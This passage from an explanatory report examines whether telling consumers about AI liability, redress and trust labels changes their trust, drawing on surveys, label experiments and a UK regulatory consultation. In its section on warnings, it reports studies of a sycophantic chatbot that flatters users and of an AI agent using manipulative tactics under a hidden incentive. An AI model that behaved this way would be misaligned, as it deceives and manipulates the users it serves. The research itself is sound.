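| The UK regulates generative AI tools well | 15.6% |
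| Providers are transparent about how the AI produces its results | 14.0% |
| Companies protect personal data and address security risks | 13.8% |
| Safeguards protect users from inappropriate use | 13.6% |
| Makers are addressing problems like bias | 13.4% |
| Providers are transparent about training data | 12.2% |
| Makers have to answer for allowing inappropriate use | 11.1% |
| People can seek compensation if something goes wrong | −6.3% |

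The method, Shapley value regression, divides the variation that overlapping factors explain among those factors. Suppose confidence in regulation alone explains 30% of the variation in people's answers, confidence in data protection alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 40%. Regulation adds 30 percentage points if it enters the calculation first and 20 if it enters second, so it gets the average, 25. Data protection adds 20 or 10, so it gets 15. These are 62.5% and 37.5% of the 40 points. With eight factors, the method averages over every possible order.

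The 11.1% for accountability is a share of what the eight factors explain together, which could be a lot or a little. It does not mean that reassuring people about accountability would raise their confidence by 11%. The scores add up to 100 only if the minus sign on compensation is ignored, so the sign shows the direction of the relationship. People who were more confident about accountability tended to be more confident in the rollout, while the relationship for compensation was negative.

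Thinks Insight & Strategy suggests that people who use AI may see themselves as responsible for how they use it and also believe that companies are rolling it out responsibly. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that users were more confident about compensation than non-users. Of the firm's five attitude groups, 54% of the most enthusiastic were confident about compensation and 76% about regulation, compared with 3% and 1% of the most hostile. Confidence about compensation therefore seems to accompany optimism about AI in general.

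The coefficient is probably negative only when the regression compares people who gave similar answers to the other seven statements. Among them, those more confident about compensation were less confident in the rollout. Perhaps people who have thought about compensation are also more aware of what can go wrong. But a regression can also produce a meaningless reversal like this when several ratings are closely related.

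Neither result shows cause and effect. Respondents gave all their ratings in one survey, so an optimistic person could have scored everything highly. People who already think AI companies behave well may also assume that these companies answer for their mistakes, in which case confidence in the rollout would lead to belief in accountability, not result from it. The survey didn't test whether reading a notice about liability changed anyone's trust. Its question was about the whole industry rather than trust in a particular chatbot, and the accountability statement concerned makers that allow misuse, not companies whose chatbots give wrong answers.

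### What people say would raise their trust

People say that redress would make them more trusting. *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, includes a 2025 survey of 4,073 US adults about AI in financial services. Asked what would increase their trust in a financial company's use of AI, 53% chose being able to opt out of AI-based decisions, 51% independent audits, 50% a simple way to dispute or appeal decisions, and 46% public reports on accuracy and bias. If an AI made an error that affected them, 48% would want a human to review the decision, 47% an explanation, 44% a correction and 40% compensation.

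Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, asked 379 people to rate the importance of 13 standards for AI language models from 1 to 100. Accountability averaged 77.4, behind privacy (87.3), safety (86.6) and security (86.0). Participants also compared four aspects of accountability in pairs. In one pair, 59% chose being able to contest an answer over having a clear statement of everyone's responsibilities. Only about 76 people judged each pair, so chance could explain that lead.

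In 12 interviews for the same study, participants knew much less about accountability than about privacy. One was unsure where to find out who is responsible or how to contest an answer. Another said explainability and privacy had mattered most to them before the discussion, but accountability did afterwards. Some people may therefore want this information only after someone has explained the subject to them.

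These answers are predictions, and people often predict their own reactions badly. Someone may say that an appeals process would increase their trust and then never notice that a service has one. Respondents in the Consumer Reports survey could also choose several measures without giving anything up. When Smith and colleagues made end-users choose, few picked recourse. But Consumer Reports asked about banks and lenders, which can refuse a person a loan, so an appeal would have a more obvious purpose there.

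### Experiments with trust labels

Experiments are better evidence because researchers can control what people see. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to rate invented smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that indicated low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. The higher the level on the label, the more people trusted the product and the less anxious they felt. Text labels produced more trust than graphical ones, but people would pay more for products with graphical labels.

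A second experiment used a label covering more than privacy. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria pictures of 16 invented products with brand logos. Most carried a small traffic light showing how far the product met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants trusted products with better labels more, and were more willing to use them and pay extra for them. Adding a line of advertising made no difference.

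Pfeuffer reports the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the data. In the 2026 experiment, the trust ratings were about 10²³¹ times more likely if the labels had an effect than if they had none. That leaves no reasonable doubt that the labels changed the ratings, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure how large the change was.

Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random to fictional products, so a green light increased trust without any product being safer. This was a sensible way to isolate the label's effect, but it also shows how easily a label can create unwarranted trust. The label probably influenced participants more than it would in a shop, because they had just learned what the colours meant and saw all of them within minutes.

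In both experiments, participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate label. Pfeuffer sees this as a bias and argues that labels should be compulsory. Intermediate trust may instead be a reasonable response to a product that could be good or bad. Even so, if users respond the same way when they aren't told about redress, a company that offers little redress benefits from not telling them.

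Labels can also show that somebody has checked an AI. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a sample of 302 that matched the Swiss census. The survey covered low-stakes uses, such as recommending music or planning a route, and high-stakes ones, such as diagnosing an illness or deciding on a loan. The certification label increased people's trust. But *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no evidence that labels increased trust. The study's explanation was that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do less for those that people already trust or distrust strongly.

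Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people who work with AI or study it. Their trust in a label depended largely on how usable it was and how credible the organisation behind it was. The interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves or leave certification to an outside body. Users' trust in a company's promise of redress might similarly depend on whether they expect anybody to enforce it.

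None of these experiments tested redress by itself. Pfeuffer's first label covered only data security and privacy. The traffic light combined seven criteria, including accountability, which covers redress in the European Commission's guidelines. Because the criteria were combined into a single coloured light, the results can't show whether participants cared about redress. A certification label concerns checks made before any harm happens, so a company could pass every audit and still leave an injured person without compensation.

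### Experiments with warnings

Warnings about a chatbot's faults are somewhat like a liability notice, because both draw attention to what could go wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants used a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its users and flatter them. Some saw no label, and others saw a statement that it was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also mentioned the possible effects of sycophancy.

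The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. Even with the larger drop in moral trust, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw no label only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter much, and the drop in trust in performance was below that threshold. The warnings also had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

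A warning may have more effect when it reveals the purpose of a conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. A third saw no label, a third saw a label identifying it as an AI, and the rest were also told that its purpose was to persuade them. Disclosing this purpose made the chatbot less persuasive.

But people did not always remember what they had read. At the end of the survey, 98% of those who had seen only the AI label recalled it, compared with 79% for the disclosure about persuasion. Among people who had seen no label, 29% said they had seen one. A company would therefore learn little about whether its liability notice worked by asking customers if they had read it.

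Trust changed most when people were shown what an AI was doing to them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People who used it rated the agent's advice as more biased than the control group did (5.55 against 4.30, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations). Even after the researchers told everyone about the agent's hidden incentive, those who had used the interface rated its advice lower than the control group did, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. Their lower trust was warranted because the agent was manipulative.

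Trust in AI in general also fell in both groups during the experiment. The researchers attribute this to participants meeting a manipulative agent, although no group met an honest one for comparison. If they are right, information about one company's failure could reduce trust in its competitors too.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that telling users they are dealing with a machine may deepen their trust, because people can know that a chatbot is not human and still form an attachment to it, as some users of Replika have. But in the sycophancy experiment, a plain statement that the chatbot was an AI had no clear effect on any measure of how participants saw it. The participants were new to the chatbot, though, and a notice might affect someone differently after months of daily conversation.

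### Liability, guarantees and admissions of fault

No experiment described here varied who would pay for a harm, what the company guaranteed or how a user could complain, and such experiments on consumer AI appear to be rare. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate how much a notice like Tallybird's would change trust, or even say with confidence whether trust would rise or fall.

The effect on trust would probably depend on the terms users were told about. Tallybird's promise might reassure people, while a company that plainly told users about a $100 cap might lose their trust, and deservedly. Companies with the worst terms therefore have the strongest reason not to advertise them. Because the effects could differ so much, an average across such notices would mean little.

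A useful experiment would give some participants an accurate chatbot and others an unreliable one, and randomly show each participant no notice, a complaints address or a binding guarantee. Participants could earn a small sum by answering tax questions and lose part of it when they followed a wrong answer. The researchers would measure how often participants checked the chatbot's answers, how often they acted on wrong ones, and how much they said they trusted it. If the guarantee increased reliance on both chatbots equally, it would have increased trust without making that trust more warranted.

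The same experiment could test admissions of fault. After a loss, the company could admit its error to half of the participants and send the others a standard apology. The researchers could then count how many in each group claimed compensation. An admission might restore trust because it shows honesty, or reduce it because it confirms that the company was careless. It could also prompt more claims, which gives a company a reason not to admit fault even if doing so would restore trust.

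If a notice changed trust by 0.11 standard deviations, the same amount that the sycophancy warnings changed performance, an experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more.

### The dispute over disclosure

Consumer groups and the technology industry disagree about whether companies should have to give people this information. Consumer Reports wants accountability and remedy to be one of five obligations for AI in financial services. It says consumers should be able to recognise a harm, understand its cause and obtain a remedy. It also says companies that deploy AI should be responsible for the harm it causes, even if somebody else built it, and should have clear internal procedures for complaints about AI. It asks lawmakers to consider giving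 injured consumers a right to sue.

The case for these proposals does not depend on whether disclosure raises trust. A borrower wrongly refused a loan needs to know how to appeal, even if knowing this makes them trust the bank less. But Consumer Reports also uses its survey to argue that consumers know what they need, although the survey shows only what people think would increase their trust.

CCIA's *Response to Call for Input* takes the opposing view, arguing that competition can often protect consumers even if they don't understand every risk. Companies such as Google and the maker of ChatGPT have valuable brands, it argues, and would damage them by taking excessive risks. CCIA is an international trade association for technology and communications firms, many of which develop AI. Its argument is most convincing for failures that make the news, such as Gemini's historical images. A missed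 insurance deadline does little harm to a brand, particularly if the victim blames themselves or never discovers the error.

CCIA also warns that standardised disclosures could overwhelm people, and compares them to cookie banners, which many users click through without reading. This is a fair objection to long notices, and it gets some support from the one in five people who forgot the disclosure about persuasion. But CCIA says it has no specific evidence on how consumers engage with disclosures about AI. It also objects that fixed disclosures would constrain a changing technology, but this applies mainly to technical promises such as not retaining data. The name of the responsible company and the deadline for answering a complaint don't have to change with every new model.

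The two organisations partly agree on liability. CCIA would hold accountable whoever controls how an AI is deployed and deals with its users, so both would hold an airline responsible for its own chatbot. But CCIA would generally not hold the developer of the underlying model liable, and it would make users liable when they misuse a tool. It also sees no reason to apply strict liability to AI in general. It says the European Commission withdrew a "strict liability proposal" in 2025, which is wrong because the withdrawn directive concerned claims based on fault.

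CCIA was responding to the DRCF's *Call for Input* (2026) of 3 June, in which the four UK regulators sought views on consumers and AI. They asked whether clear complaint routes, with escalation to an ombudsman or regulator, increase consumer confidence, and whether regulators should mandate strict liability to make redress easier. The DRCF also suggested exploring whether consumers benefit from knowing that protections are in place. It set deadlines of 3 July for answers about consumer attitudes and 2 September for answers about policy, and said the responses might inform later work, including a forum in 2027.

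CCIA replied that complaint routes should remain where people already expect them, and that elsewhere they could be a disproportionate burden. It did not say whether they increase confidence, and it did not answer when asked which forms of redress exist today and whether consumers trust them.
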